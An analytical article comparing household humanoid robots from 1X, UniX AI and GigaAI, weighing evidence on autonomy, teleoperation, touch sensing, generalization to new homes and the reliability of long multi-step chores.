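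In July 1X announced new hands with 25 degrees of freedom each, counting three at the wrist, and said they would "make data the only barrier to capabilities". This is a large claim for the hardware, but it also implies that the robot still lacks the data to use it. In 1X's videos NEO picks coins out of a wallet, plugs in a charger and handles grapes. 钟, citing an interview in WIRED, reports that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, sensibly concludes that the hands are impressive but NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can take on everyday chores.

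In October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as working under an operator in a headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). This is the magazine's summary, not a statement from 1X, and it probably understates what the software does alone, given the simple functions 1X promised from the first day. But it fits the company's plan to have people handle whatever NEO hasn't learned.

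### GigaAI's household trials

Huang Guan founded GigaAI in 2023 after heading visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*. The company showed its household robot, the SeeLight S1, in Wuhan on 20 May 2026. Its demonstration footage shows much the same chores as UniX AI's. The robot chops vegetables, fries eggs, loads washing machines, hangs up laundry, makes beds and opens curtains, according to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots*.

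On 9 June, the China Daily report *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (Chen and Liu, 2026) said that GigaAI planned to send 100 robots to ordinary households free of charge. Families would not have to pay for an unproven machine, and because the company chooses the homes, it can include difficult ones. Zhu, a GigaAI representative, told Stuff (2026) that the trials would include homes with elderly residents, children and "varying domestic needs".

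The number of homes matters for what a trial can prove. Suppose the robot either manages a given chore in a home or fails. If it succeeds in all of *n* homes picked at random, the share of all such homes where it would fail is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a robot succeeds in every home tested, the upper limit on its failure rate across all homes is 45% after five homes and 3% after 100. This is a strong argument for GigaAI's approach over a handful of filmed flats, provided that the company publishes the failures and the homes differ from one another.

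The homes in GigaAI's trial may not have differed much at first. Humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, which relies on Fast Company, says that the first 100 robots would go to the homes of GigaAI's employees, and that free trials elsewhere in Wuhan would follow in the first half of 2027. eWeek's account of the demonstration footage gives the same order and places the employee housing near high-tech industrial zones. Flats in such developments often share a few floor plans, and employees have reasons to be patient with their employer's robot.

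Other reports give different dates. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) said on 7 June that the first 100 were already in place, two days before China Daily described a plan. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) dated the free trials in central Wuhan to the autumn, while Zhu spoke of the third quarter. Much of the disagreement would make sense if the robots already in place were in staff housing and the later dates referred to the public. That wouldn't explain why one account has the public stage beginning in the third quarter of 2026 and another in 2027. China Daily is the best of these sources for the plan itself.

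GigaAI's sequence of trials first and sales second is also less strict than it sounds. Yicai Global reported in June that the company already had about 100 orders for the S1 and would begin mass delivery in the next quarter. If the public trials run through the first half of 2027, GigaAI would have almost no time to act on the results before the shop launch, which Humanoid.guide lists for June 2027.

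Other roboticists also support having robots learn in homes. Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan told AFP that "we don't have a robot internet yet", meaning that robots have no existing store of experience comparable to the text used to train language models. He thinks researchers learn much more by putting a robot out in the world than by keeping it in the lab. An engineer at X Square, another Chinese company that sends robots into homes, similarly said that data from unfamiliar rooms is valuable. Yang would agree with both of them, but he differs with GigaAI over whether to call a robot at that stage an experiment or a product.

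### Brooks on touch

Many robot makers expect neural networks to learn dexterity from huge amounts of data, as they learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text. Brooks replies that in each of those earlier cases, engineers had already put the data into a useful form. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed. Image networks have a structure modelled on the visual cortex, which lets them recognize a cat anywhere in the picture. Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words.

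People have long recorded sounds and pictures and played them back elsewhere, but he argues that they have no established way to do the same with touch, which is central to dexterity. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she took about four times as long and fumbled repeatedly, although she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand.

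Brooks concludes from this that companies which train robots on video of human hands, such as Figure and Tesla, are leaving out the most important part. He thinks remote operation is only a little better, because operators feel hardly any force or touch through their equipment, and the robot can't learn from a signal that nobody recorded. He accepts that it works for folding towels, where pinching and pulling are enough and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm. But he puts the "first profitable deployment of humanoid robots even with minimal dexterity" more than ten years away.

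Brooks has a stake in this debate, though that doesn't weaken the evidence about touch. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains in the essay that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over.

In the comments, one reader challenged Brooks with the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object unseen. Another reader said that sceptics had once expected language models to fail because they had no experience of the things words refer to. This objection is stronger, since a network trained on enough video might likewise learn to infer forces from images. But the same reader added that there is no internet-sized dataset for dexterity, which greatly weakens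 the objection for now. A third suggested that other sensors could replace touch. Brooks didn't dispute this and said he was criticising training with ordinary cameras alone, which is a much narrower claim than the one in his essay's title.

Since then, NEO has gained new hands that measure pressure, the point of contact and the sideways force that warns of a slip. 1X says they are needed because vision alone is not enough for many tasks, which is also Brooks's argument. Figure's Helix 02 system now combines vision and touch in one control loop, according to Sacra's investment research note *Hardware-Software Co-Design Enables Dexterity*, and 钟 says that it washed dishes autonomously earlier in 2026. If these accounts are right, one of the two companies Brooks named has dropped the approach he criticized, which supports his diagnosis but makes his ten-year estimate look too long.

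1X's world model is harder to reconcile with Brooks's argument. It learns mainly from internet video, and a video of someone ironing does not record how hard they press. NEO's demonstration suggests that a robot can complete some such tasks anyway. But Brooks doubts that it can do so reliably, without scorching the shirt, and a selected clip can't settle that. Forecasts still differ widely. Scientific American sets his estimate beside that of Jensen Huang, whose chip company, Nvidia, sells the computers that robot makers use. In March 2025, Huang called the gap "a few-years-away problem".

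### Brooks on walking robots

Brooks's second argument is that today's walking robots are dangerous when they fall. They keep their balance with powerful motors that put a lot of energy into the legs very quickly. If a robot can't regain its balance, its legs swing freely with that energy and can badly injure anyone in the way. He advises people to "not come closer than 3 meters to a full size walking robot", a distance few kitchens have room for.

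Small humanoids feel safe to stand beside, but Brooks warns that this is a poor guide to large ones. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass grows eightfold, and he says the energy does too. But the energy gravity supplies in a fall grows sixteenfold, because the larger robot also has twice as far to drop.

This argument applies less to NEO, which is about 1.68 m tall but light. If its centre of mass dropped by an assumed 0.8 m in a fall, it would gain about 235 joules, as much as a 12 kg suitcase falling two metres. An 80 kg robot would gain about 630 joules from the same 0.8 m drop. NEO's padding and yielding joints should also help. It could still hurt a small child, and it is no longer light when carrying its full 25 kg load.

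On this point Brooks's view favours UniX AI. In the comments he calls wheeled robots "inherently safer" than one that can fall on someone when it loses power. He also predicts that humanoids will soon have wheels for feet, and often two-fingered grippers for hands, and that people will still call them humanoids. He published this prediction, which describes Panther fairly well, five months before UniX AI showed the robot.

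Brooks's argument about touch counts against the company. Yang might well accept it, since his Touch and Go dataset is an early attempt at the kind of recording Brooks says is missing. But it is unclear whether Panther's grippers can sense touch, and a gripper that can't detect a glass starting to slip is a serious handicap in a kitchen. 1X adds that a two-fingered gripper limits a robot to "pick, place, push". This is an exaggeration, because Panther also pours and wipes in its videos.

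### Where the views part

1X and UniX AI disagree most openly about robots working without human help. 1X counts a chore as a success for the customer even if a person wearing a headset controlled the robot remotely, and tells the customer so. UniX AI stresses that nobody staged or scripted Panther's household tests, but that does not rule out human help. A fair comparison would need the number of interventions per chore and how long each one lasted.

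They also have different reasons for expecting robots to cope with new homes. UniX AI relies on varied experience from its own machines, while 1X relies increasingly on internet video. GigaAI's plan would be the most direct test of whether robots can cope with new homes if it reached a hundred dissimilar ones. Brooks thinks that videos of robot hands doing one task are little evidence of how they would do on the next task, let alone in the next house.

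"Deployment" can mean a filmed test in Suzhou, a NEO that a customer has bought but a stranger partly operates remotely, or a free robot in an employee's flat. Each company can therefore claim that it has reached real homes, or soon will, without contradicting the others.

The three companies differ on price, including who should pay while the robot learns. 1X asks early buyers for $20,000 and their data, UniX AI is looking for wealthy households, and GigaAI planned to pay for its trials itself.

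Panther is nearly three times as heavy as NEO and would do more damage if it fell. But it stays upright when the power fails, at least on a level floor, while NEO has to keep working to stay upright.

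## Whether Panther's software can handle an unfamiliar home

UniX AI says three software systems let Panther handle a home it has never seen. UniFlex learns movements from a few demonstrations, UniTouch combines sight and touch, and UniCortex splits long jobs into steps and changes the plan when something goes wrong. UniTouch began as a research paper, which is publicly available. Brief searches found no paper on UniFlex or UniCortex, so the only accounts of them come from the company and its founder.

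### UniFlex and learning from a few demonstrations

Many robotics companies are betting on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. Yang told KrASIA in 2025 that he believes in VLAs in the long run, but that robot data was still too scarce to make them practical. UniFlex instead uses one part of the software to find the key points for an action, which for a door might include the handle, and another to work out the hand's path.

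Yang likened UniFlex to dynamic movement primitives, an older technique in which a virtual spring pulls the robot's hand towards its goal while a learned push gives the path its shape. Along one direction, and for a movement of fixed duration, the hand's position *x* follows

*ẍ* = *K*(*g* − *x*) − *Dẋ* + (*g* − *x*₀)*f*(*t*)

Here *x*₀ is the starting point, *g* is the goal, and *ẋ* and *ẍ* are the hand's velocity and acceleration. *K* and *D* set the stiffness and damping of the spring, and *f*(*t*) is the learned push at time *t*. One demonstration is enough to work out *f*(*t*). The push grows in proportion to the distance between start and goal, so moving the goal stretches the path without changing its shape. If the robot learned to reach a handle 40 cm away and the next home's handle is 50 cm away, every part of the movement grows by a quarter.

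UniX AI has not published UniFlex's equations, so the similarity may be loose. But it would explain how Yang's robots can learn a new task from five to ten demonstrations instead of the hundreds a neural network usually needs, because the robot would only have to learn the shape of a movement. In its mid-April release, carried by IPS News, UniX AI credits a pre-trained perception model with much of the ability to cope with new surroundings.

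The drawback is that perception has to handle nearly everything new about a home. If the software locates the handle 3 cm too far to the left, the gripper will go to the wrong spot even if its path has the right shape. Stretching a path also doesn't help when the new home requires a different movement, such as pushing on a cupboard that has no handle so that it springs open. The metre-wide door that forced UniX AI to retrain its robots at the 2025 Games seems to have been a problem of this kind.

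Yang gave KrASIA the modest example of a robot that could close different doors when the design or position of the handle changes slightly. By 12 April, UniX AI was crediting UniFlex with "rapid spatial understanding of unfamiliar homes". A few days later it made a weaker, more believable claim of "early emergent capabilities" in performing tasks more generally.

### How UniTouch learns

Yang, Feng and colleagues published the original UniTouch research, *Binding Touch to Everything*, in January 2024, about three months before Yang founded the company. The touch sensors in the study are small cameras behind a pad of soft gel. An object pressing on the gel dents it, and the camera photographs the dents. The resulting pictures suit neural networks designed for images, but they are scarce because somebody has to press a sensor against each object. Each type of sensor also produces pictures with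 its own colours and distortions.

The researchers worked around the scarcity by building on ImageBind, an existing network that converts a photo into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. ImageBind gives similar embeddings to photos, words and sounds that belong together. The researchers trained a second network to give each touch picture an embedding close to that of an ordinary photo of the same object. If the embedding of a brick wall's photo is already close to that of the word "brick", the touch picture's embedding ends up close to the word's too, although nobody labelled the touch picture.

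The training uses a contrastive loss, a score that is low when the network matches each touch to the right photo and high when it confuses it with others. For touch *i* in a batch of *B* pairs, the loss is

*L*ᵢ = −log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) ]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between touch *i* and photo *j*, the sum runs over all *B* photos, and *τ* is a constant called the temperature, which the researchers set at 0.07.

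Suppose a touch has a similarity of 0.50 with its own photo and of 0.45 and 0.30 with two others. Dividing each similarity by the temperature, 0.07, and taking exponentials gives about 1,265, 619 and 73. The true photo's share of the total, about 0.65, is used as the probability of a correct match, and the loss is about 0.44. With a temperature of 1, the share would be only 0.36, hardly better than a random guess among three, so the low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. At 0.07, if training raised the true similarity to 0.60 and left the other two unchanged, the probability would rise to 0.88 and the loss would fall to 0.12.

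The full loss averages this over the batch and adds the same calculation in the other direction, from photos to touches. Real batches held 48 pairs on each of four graphics processors, so the network had to rule out far more wrong answers than in the example.

To handle differences between sensors, the researchers gave the network five extra inputs, called sensor tokens, for each of the three sensor types in the training data. The tokens are adjustable lists of numbers that can represent a sensor's background colour and calibration, so the rest of the network can learn about texture and shape. When a picture comes from a new type of sensor, the network compares it with the average picture from each known sensor and uses the tokens of the closest one.

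The mix of datasets in each batch also mattered. With a random mix, the network could reject most of the wrong photos because they came from a different dataset, so it learned less about touch. The researchers therefore took 75% of each batch, or 36 of 48 pairs, from one dataset. Most of the wrong photos then resembled the right one, and the remaining quarter of the batch still exposed the network to other sensors.

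UniX AI overstates some of this work. It calls Touch and Go the "largest existing vision-haptic dataset", but according to Yang's own 2024 paper, that dataset has 120,000 examples and another, YCB-Slide, has 183,000.

### From judging a grasp to making one

The test closest to housework was judging whether a robot's grip on an object would hold. Yang and colleagues used The Feeling of Success, a dataset containing touch pictures from real robot grasps. They froze the touch network and trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers, to separate good grasps from bad ones. The classifier was right 82.3% of the time. With no training on the task, the network only compared each touch with written descriptions and was right 65.5% of the time, against 52.3% by chance.

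These are good results, but most of the accuracy doesn't depend on UniTouch. Features from a network trained on ordinary photos reached 75.9% on the same test, and an earlier touch network reached 80.3%. UniTouch looks more useful when the sensor is unfamiliar. On simulated grasps with a sensor it hadn't been trained on, it scored 75.8% with a trained classifier and 64.7% without one, compared with 50.7% by chance.

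A classifier that is right 82.3% of the time would also be less helpful in a kitchen than it sounds. About half the grasps in the dataset fail, but a useful household robot would fail far less often. Suppose 95% of its grasps would hold and the classifier is equally accurate on good and bad ones. In 1,000 grasps, it would catch 41 of the 50 bad ones but also flag 168 good ones. About four out of five alarms would be false, and stopping for each of them would slow the robot down considerably.

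Controlling a robot is harder still, because the robot must decide what to do about a poor grip. It can squeeze harder, turn its wrist or put the object down, and each choice changes what it senses next. A recording contains only the results of the actions the recorded robot took. If Panther tips a greasy pan a little too far, it is soon in a situation the data may not cover. The UniTouch experiments test recognition, matching and the generation of images and text, but they don't test a robot doing a chore.

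### Touch without touch sensors

Panther seems to use UniTouch differently than those grasping tests did. Yang told CGTN Europe that the model connects touch with vision so that "we can generate tactile signal even without touching the object". He wanted to avoid the expense of real touch sensors. UniX AI called this "vision-generated touch" in its mid-April release.

Yang told KrASIA that UniX AI feeds touch signals into UniFlex's key points so that the robot can "imagine" how an object should feel. The idea comes from the 2024 paper, whose method includes a network that produces a touch picture from a photo. This could be useful before contact, since a robot that sees a peach can expect it to be soft and start with a gentle grip.

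But a generated touch is predicted from a photo and contains no new measurement of the object. Two milk cartons that look the same will produce the same prediction even if one is full and the other is empty. A prediction made before contact also cannot show that a wet glass has begun to slip. UniX AI said on 12 April that UniTouch judges an object's weight and the state of the grip "in real time", but it would need another source of information to do so. Panther could estimate weight from the load on its arm motors, but detecting a slip would be much harder without a sensor in the gripper.

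Research on real touch sensors suggests what Panther may be missing. In *ManiFeel*, Luu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms by imitation on six tasks, using cameras, touch sensors or both. They averaged each success rate over 1,500 attempts.

| Task | Vision only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out a golf ball in dim light | 30.3% | 39.0% | 60.8% |
| Finding and lifting a battery in a closed container | 42.9% | 63.5% | 55.6% |
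| Inserting a peg in a closed container | 29.3% | 38.7% | 31.6% |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 51.1% | 2.1% | 51.4% |
| Plugging in a power plug | 52.3% | 22.5% | 55.1% |
| Fitting a gear between others | 43.7% | 0.6% | 22.0% |

Touch helped most when the cameras had a poor view, as they would in a home at the back of a dark cupboard or in a sink full of suds. When the view was clear, adding touch barely improved the success rate at plugging things in and halved it at fitting a gear. Luu and colleagues blame their crude method of combining touch and camera data. A better touch network raised the success rate for the gear task by just over 12 percentage points, but it was still lower than with vision alone.

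In *UniVTAC*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They trained a touch network on about 206,000 simulated contacts and added it to robot control software. Average success rose by 17.1% on eight simulated tasks and by 25% in tests on real robots. They chose tasks that depend on touch, such as insertion, so the gain over a whole day of housework would probably be smaller.

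Both studies used sensor signals, real or simulated, from actual contact, so neither is evidence that touch data generated from a photo would help as much. Brooks's objection about missing touch data applies most directly to Panther on this point. But plenty of housework involves sturdy objects in plain view, and robots without a sense of touch have done some of it in unfamiliar homes.

### Robots in homes they have never seen

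The most detailed evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that makes software for other companies' robots and for its own experiments. Its π0.5 model is a VLA, the type of system that Yang considered impractical for now. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested the model on robots with much the same layout as Panther: two arms with two-fingered grippers, a wheeled base that could move in any direction, and a torso that went up and down. Each arm had six joints, compared with eight on Panther's. The robots had cameras on both wrists but no touch sensors.

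The model uses a single network and works in two stages. Given an order such as "clean the bedroom", it uses camera images to generate a short instruction, such as "pick up the pillow". It then generates one second of movement to carry out that instruction. It can generate a new instruction as the room changes.

About 400 hours of the training data came from wheeled robots doing chores in around 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including robot arms fixed to tables in many other homes, laboratory robots, and pictures and text from the web. People also coached the robot through jobs by telling it what to do next.

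Black and colleagues then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and each job took about two to five minutes. The researchers averaged the scores over ten trials and gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. They found that the robots succeeded consistently in each home. The model could also manage longer jobs of 10 to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a whole kitchen.

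Physical Intelligence's research summary *π0.5* (2025) gives success rates from mock homes that were also new to the robot. The model completed 83% of the individual parts of ordinary cleaning tasks, such as moving one plate to the sink. When people named unfamiliar kinds of objects for it to put in a drawer, it succeeded 94% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that unfamiliar objects are easier. If errors were independent, a robot with an 83% success rate per item would leave at least one of eight dishes out of place in most attempts.

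The researchers also varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104, keeping the amount of data the same. Performance generally improved with more homes. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This strongly supports Yang's rule that variety matters more than volume.

Tests that removed parts of the training data support the same conclusion. Success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 31% without the data from fixed arms in other homes, and to 74% without the web data. A company that has gathered most of its data in hotels would have reason to worry about the first result.

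It also raises doubts about Yang's reason for avoiding VLAs. A fleet of 100 robots could record 400 hours a day if each worked four hours, so a company that delivers 100 robots a month should not be short of hours. It might instead lack variety and good demonstrations. Recordings of a robot's own clumsy attempts at making a hotel bed don't provide the same training data as recordings of a skilled operator tidying a hundred different homes.

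Three real homes are still a very small sample. By the formula in the discussion of GigaAI's trials, a robot that succeeded in three randomly chosen homes could still fail in up to 63% of others. The mock homes add useful evidence, but a room furnished by researchers is likely to be easier for a robot than one a family has lived in for ten years.

The model also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. The robot's arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The model had little memory, which limited it on jobs that involve moving between rooms or remembering where something is stored.

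### Long jobs and UniCortex

UniX AI says UniCortex is the part of Panther that handles long jobs. It breaks a task such as making breakfast into steps, and it can stop, make a new plan and resume. The company has not explained how UniCortex chooses the steps or detects a failed one, or what information it keeps after an interruption.

The π0.5 experiments suggest that these details matter a lot. In mock homes, Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next step while keeping the movement software the same. The full model did best, better even than a human expert choosing the steps. GPT-4, a general language model with no training on the robot's data, did worst. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4, so that gap may have narrowed. But a particular robot can't always carry out a sensible plan, and a planner that has learned from the robot's own experience is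 more likely to choose steps it can perform. If UniCortex has learned from thousands of hours of Wanda's work in hotels, it could be good at this. If it is a general language model with a list of Panther's skills, it could easily choose a movement that the arms can't reliably perform.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to raise success rates and speed. It announced π0.7 on 16 April 2026, in the same week as UniX AI's largest claims. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the model can combine skills from different tasks to use new kitchen appliances, and it enabled a robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. The company calls these results the "first signs of compositional generalization". The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization,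 flaws included* reports that π0.7 uses a four-billion-parameter language model and a smaller network for movements, and that the company credits its training method more than this design.

Robots working for paying customers still get help from people. Physical Intelligence has published an account from a business that uses its models in robots that fold laundry in laundromats and homes. The business reports better folds and faster work, and it tracks how often its remote specialists intervene. These robots repeat a single chore, using one of the strongest robot models available.

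### What is plausible for Panther

Panther's body is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The π0.5 robots had simpler arms, similar grippers and no touch sensors, yet they tidied kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen. Panther could plausibly put dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket in an unfamiliar flat if its software is good enough. Cooking is harder because it involves heat, liquids and food that changes as it cooks.

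Physical Intelligence's results don't show that UniX AI's software is good enough for an unfamiliar home. UniFlex is a different kind of system with different training data, and UniX AI calls all three of its systems proprietary. UniX AI could eventually use another company's model. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models in a test programme that lets customers upload data, adapt the models and run them on their own robots, but there is no sign that Panther uses one.

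UniFlex could also make Panther useful in a new home without much generalization. An engineer could visit and record a handful of demonstrations for each movement, leaving the robot with skills that fit that kitchen. If making breakfast took twenty movements and each needed ten one-minute demonstrations, the visit would take a little over three hours, or less if the robot already knew some of the movements. This service might suit a wealthy buyer, but the family would need another visit if it bought a different coffee machine.

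Yang himself expects general ability to take much longer. In a fuller transcript of the CGTN interview, FindTube's *AI robots could outgrow smartphones, says UniX AI CEO*, he said that a robot able to handle new skills, places and objects would "need a lot of years". He thought robots that do a limited set of tasks in varied settings were perhaps a year or less away. His examples were a night guard who works in different buildings and a robot that opens different kinds of doors. A machine that cooks, makes beds and cleans bathrooms in any home seems closer to the general robot than to the limited ones.

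The Suzhou tests could show how well Panther handles an unfamiliar home if UniX AI published more about them. The company doesn't say whether its engineers had recorded demonstrations in those homes beforehand. That greatly affects what the tests mean, and viewers can't tell from a video whether it happened. In Black and colleagues' experiment, the model trained in the test homes performed about as well as the one that had never seen them.

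## Whether Panther has been shown to work without human help

People can help a robot before a chore as well as during it. If a robot cooks breakfast by itself, that counts as autonomous even if an engineer recorded demonstrations in the same kitchen the day before, but a family thinking of buying one would still want to know about the demonstrations.

UniX AI has published little about either kind of help. In its releases of 8 and 12 April, it called only one Panther performance, a tea-making demonstration for investors, "fully autonomous". It did not use the term for the household tests.

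### The household video

UniX AI's household video shows a day of housework. Ticong describes Panther waking the user, making the bed and preparing breakfast, then cleaning rooms and the toilet. Rock-Torcivia also mentions it doing laundry and dusting a living room. Neither they nor Live Science discusses cuts in the video, its playback speed or whether anyone was controlling the robot. All three articles draw on the company's material, and none describes a reporter watching the robot in a home.

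Cuts let a film-maker leave out failures. Suppose a robot succeeds at each of eight chores 30% of the time. A crew that films ten attempts at each has a 97% chance of getting at least one good take of any given chore, and an 80% chance of getting good takes of all eight. The same robot would complete all eight in a row about once in 15,000 tries. An uncut film of a whole morning would be much better evidence, even with a few mistakes.

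Playback speed is easier to check, since running water and walking people look wrong when footage is sped up. It also matters, because a robot that takes 20 minutes to make a bed appears to take two at ten times the speed.

On 12 April, UniX AI said that Panther had worked in real homes "without staging, scripting or laboratory constraints". This wording does not rule out remote control. Staging normally means arranging a scene for the camera or the robot, and scripting means fixing the movements in advance, so a person could steer Panther through an untidy flat without doing either. The company also called the work "end-to-end" and "continuous", which could equally describe a remotely controlled robot. It may not have thought to mention steering. But four days earlier it had made a point of calling the tea-making autonomous, and saying the same about Panther's work in homes would have been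 the most impressive claim in the release.

In that release, UniX AI did not give the number of homes, attempts or interventions, the success rate, or the length of the tests. Taken literally, its claim is that Panther completed five kinds of chore at least once each, in more than one home.

UniX AI's LinkedIn statement is a better guide to what Panther could do alone. The company said it would start with structured, repeatable tasks and expected Panther to become "more context-aware" only later. Panther could plausibly make a familiar bed by itself, or fetch a cup that is always on the same shelf, since software that learns from a few demonstrations should do best at such jobs.

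### Tea in Shenzhen and the February clips

Panther made tea live at the Morgan Stanley summit, so the company could not have cut or sped up the performance. UniX AI says it was fully autonomous. This is the clearest claim of autonomy for Panther itself, though it comes from the company.

UniX AI does not say who laid out the tea things, how often the team had rehearsed or whether the robot needed more than one try. If the cups and kettle were in known positions, Panther could have followed a stored sequence of movements with small corrections. Wanda had poured tea less precisely under the bright lights at CES, so Panther's success at another public event 12 weeks later is a modest sign of progress. But even if the demonstration were a fair sample, one success in one attempt would only rule out a failure rate above 95%, with 95% confidence.

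The clips from February show individual skills. According to Gasgoo, the embroidery demonstrated control to within millimetres and the golf swing tested how well the two arms shared the force. These are good tests of motors and joints, but a robot can do both by repeating a stored path, just as an embroidery machine stitches accurately by following a stored pattern.

The wine and clothing clips are better evidence of autonomy. UniX AI said its software predicted how the wine would rise in the glass and moved the robot's grip points as a person's pose changed. Neither function would be much use to a human operator making the decisions, so the software probably controlled at least part of those movements. Gasgoo does not report how many takes the company needed. The card game, which involved separating thin sheets over a long sequence, is probably closest to the sustained work a home requires.

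### The 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games

UniX AI's competition medals have an advantage over its films as evidence because referees watched the robots. However, the Games took place before Panther's launch. Yang told KrASIA that the company showed an experimental third-generation Wanda there, which had just been assembled and ran software the company had not fully tested. The second-generation Wanda was the backup. He did not say which model won which medal.

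The organizers set out the hotel contests in their rulebook, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), dated 7 July and open to later changes. They planned to hold the cleaning event in a mock hotel room five metres square. The robot had 20 minutes to open the door, put nine pieces of rubbish in a bin, leave, close the door and return to its starting point. It lost credit for the rubbish if it didn't get back. Each team had two attempts and could choose which one counted.

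The organizers made the task easier for the robots by describing the rubbish in advance, including the colours of the drinks cans and paper balls, and by letting teams map the room beforehand. Oitzman (2025), in *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight*, also notes that teams had months to prepare for obstacles described in the manual.

The organizers also allowed remote control, with the operator behind an opaque wall outside the room. Before subtracting penalties, they multiplied an autonomous robot's points by 1.5 and left a remotely controlled robot's points unchanged. The door and the nine pieces of rubbish were together worth 89 points, and the fastest team to finish earned five more. (The scoring table also lists a fourth paper ball that the description of the room doesn't mention.) A perfect remotely controlled run could score 94. An autonomous robot could leave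 behind the two most valuable items, a crushed bottle and a plastic bag, and still beat that with 97.5.

In the 100-metre sprint, the robot that crossed the line third won because of a similar bonus for autonomy, Oitzman reports. People steered many of the other runners and boxers with joysticks or tablets.

UniX AI's cleaning robot was probably autonomous too, because the team fixed its door-closing problem by recording new demonstrations and retraining the software. A team planning to steer the robot could have practised closing the door by remote control instead. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'* also describes the cleaning contest as a display of autonomous operation, though not specifically for UniX AI's robot.

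The penalties for human help were light, however. An autonomous robot lost two points for each further voice command after the start. A team could have prompted its robot ten times during a perfect run in the fastest time and still scored 121, far more than any remotely controlled robot could.

CNBC's *Tesla Optimus rival Unitree shines at the ‘World Humanoid Robot Games’* (2025) reports that referees called opening and closing the door the biggest obstacle in the cleaning contest. The door's width surprised UniX AI's team at the venue, and the robot's method failed on it. The rulebook, published in July, more than five weeks before the Games, had given the width as about one metre. UniX AI may have trained the robot before the rules came out, or missed the detail.

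The reception contest was simpler in some ways. Robots delivered empty suitcases, with the handles already pulled out, to stickers that stood in for numbered doors. They had 20 minutes per round, with one suitcase in the first round, three in the next and five in the final. Every route was at least two metres wide, which suited wheeled robots. Yang said UniX AI had spent more than a month changing its hardware to handle a luggage cart before the organizers dropped that part of the task. In the July rules, using the cart was optional.

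Neither CNBC nor KrASIA reports a finishing time or score for UniX AI's robots, or whether they ran autonomously. If the winning cleaner picked up everything within the limit, it averaged at most about two minutes and 13 seconds per item, including the door. Yang said his robots were still slower than hotel staff.

In the 12 April release, UniX AI cited its medals as "validating performance in real-world complex environments". That overstates the result, because the cleaning contest used a mock room and a published list of rubbish. The result does show that the company could build a robot that picked up familiar objects better than its competitors' robots did, probably without human help. Panther may well have inherited some of that ability.

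### The 2026 fire drill

UniX AI competed again at the second Games in August 2026, in a harder contest at a real fire station. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that robots had 30 minutes to identify two randomly placed mock hazards, find and close three valves, and operate a fire extinguisher. Rain and changing light made it harder for them to recognize objects. UniX AI was one of only three teams to finish, out of the 12 that competed that day.

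Its robot failed to line up its hand with the extinguisher and had to try again. The engineers had planned for this by allowing up to three tries. According to Notebookcheck's *Humanoids flop in first real firefighting drill at World Robot Games* (2026), the robot was also much slower than a human firefighter.

Neither report names the UniX AI model or says whether a person controlled it. Daily News (2026) reports that the organizers still allowed remote control in the scenario-based events that year, at half the scoring weight of full autonomy. According to eWeek, some teams also used virtual-reality equipment to adjust their robots shortly before their runs.

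This is still the best independent evidence that a UniX AI robot can finish a long job in difficult conditions. If the robot detected and corrected its own mistake, that would be especially encouraging for housework, because a home robot will make mistakes every day.

### Why long jobs need very reliable steps

If a job has *n* steps, each with the same probability *p* of success, and one failure ends the job, the chance of finishing is

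*pⁿ*

Making breakfast and clearing up afterwards could easily involve 40 steps. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish only 13% of such jobs. It would finish 67% if it got each step right 99% of the time, and 96% at 99.9%. With four such jobs a day, the 99% robot would fail more than once a day and the 99.9% robot about once a week. These figures assume that a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at another.

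Robots don't have to give up after a failed step, though. Let *r* be the share of failures that the robot notices and that leave it able to try again. With one retry, the chance of completing a step becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)*rp*

The first term covers success on the first try, and the second covers a recoverable failure followed by success on the second try. The table gives the chance of finishing a 40-step job.

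| Success rate per try | No retries | One retry, possible after 80% of failures | One retry, possible after every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 62% | 90% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% | 99.6% |
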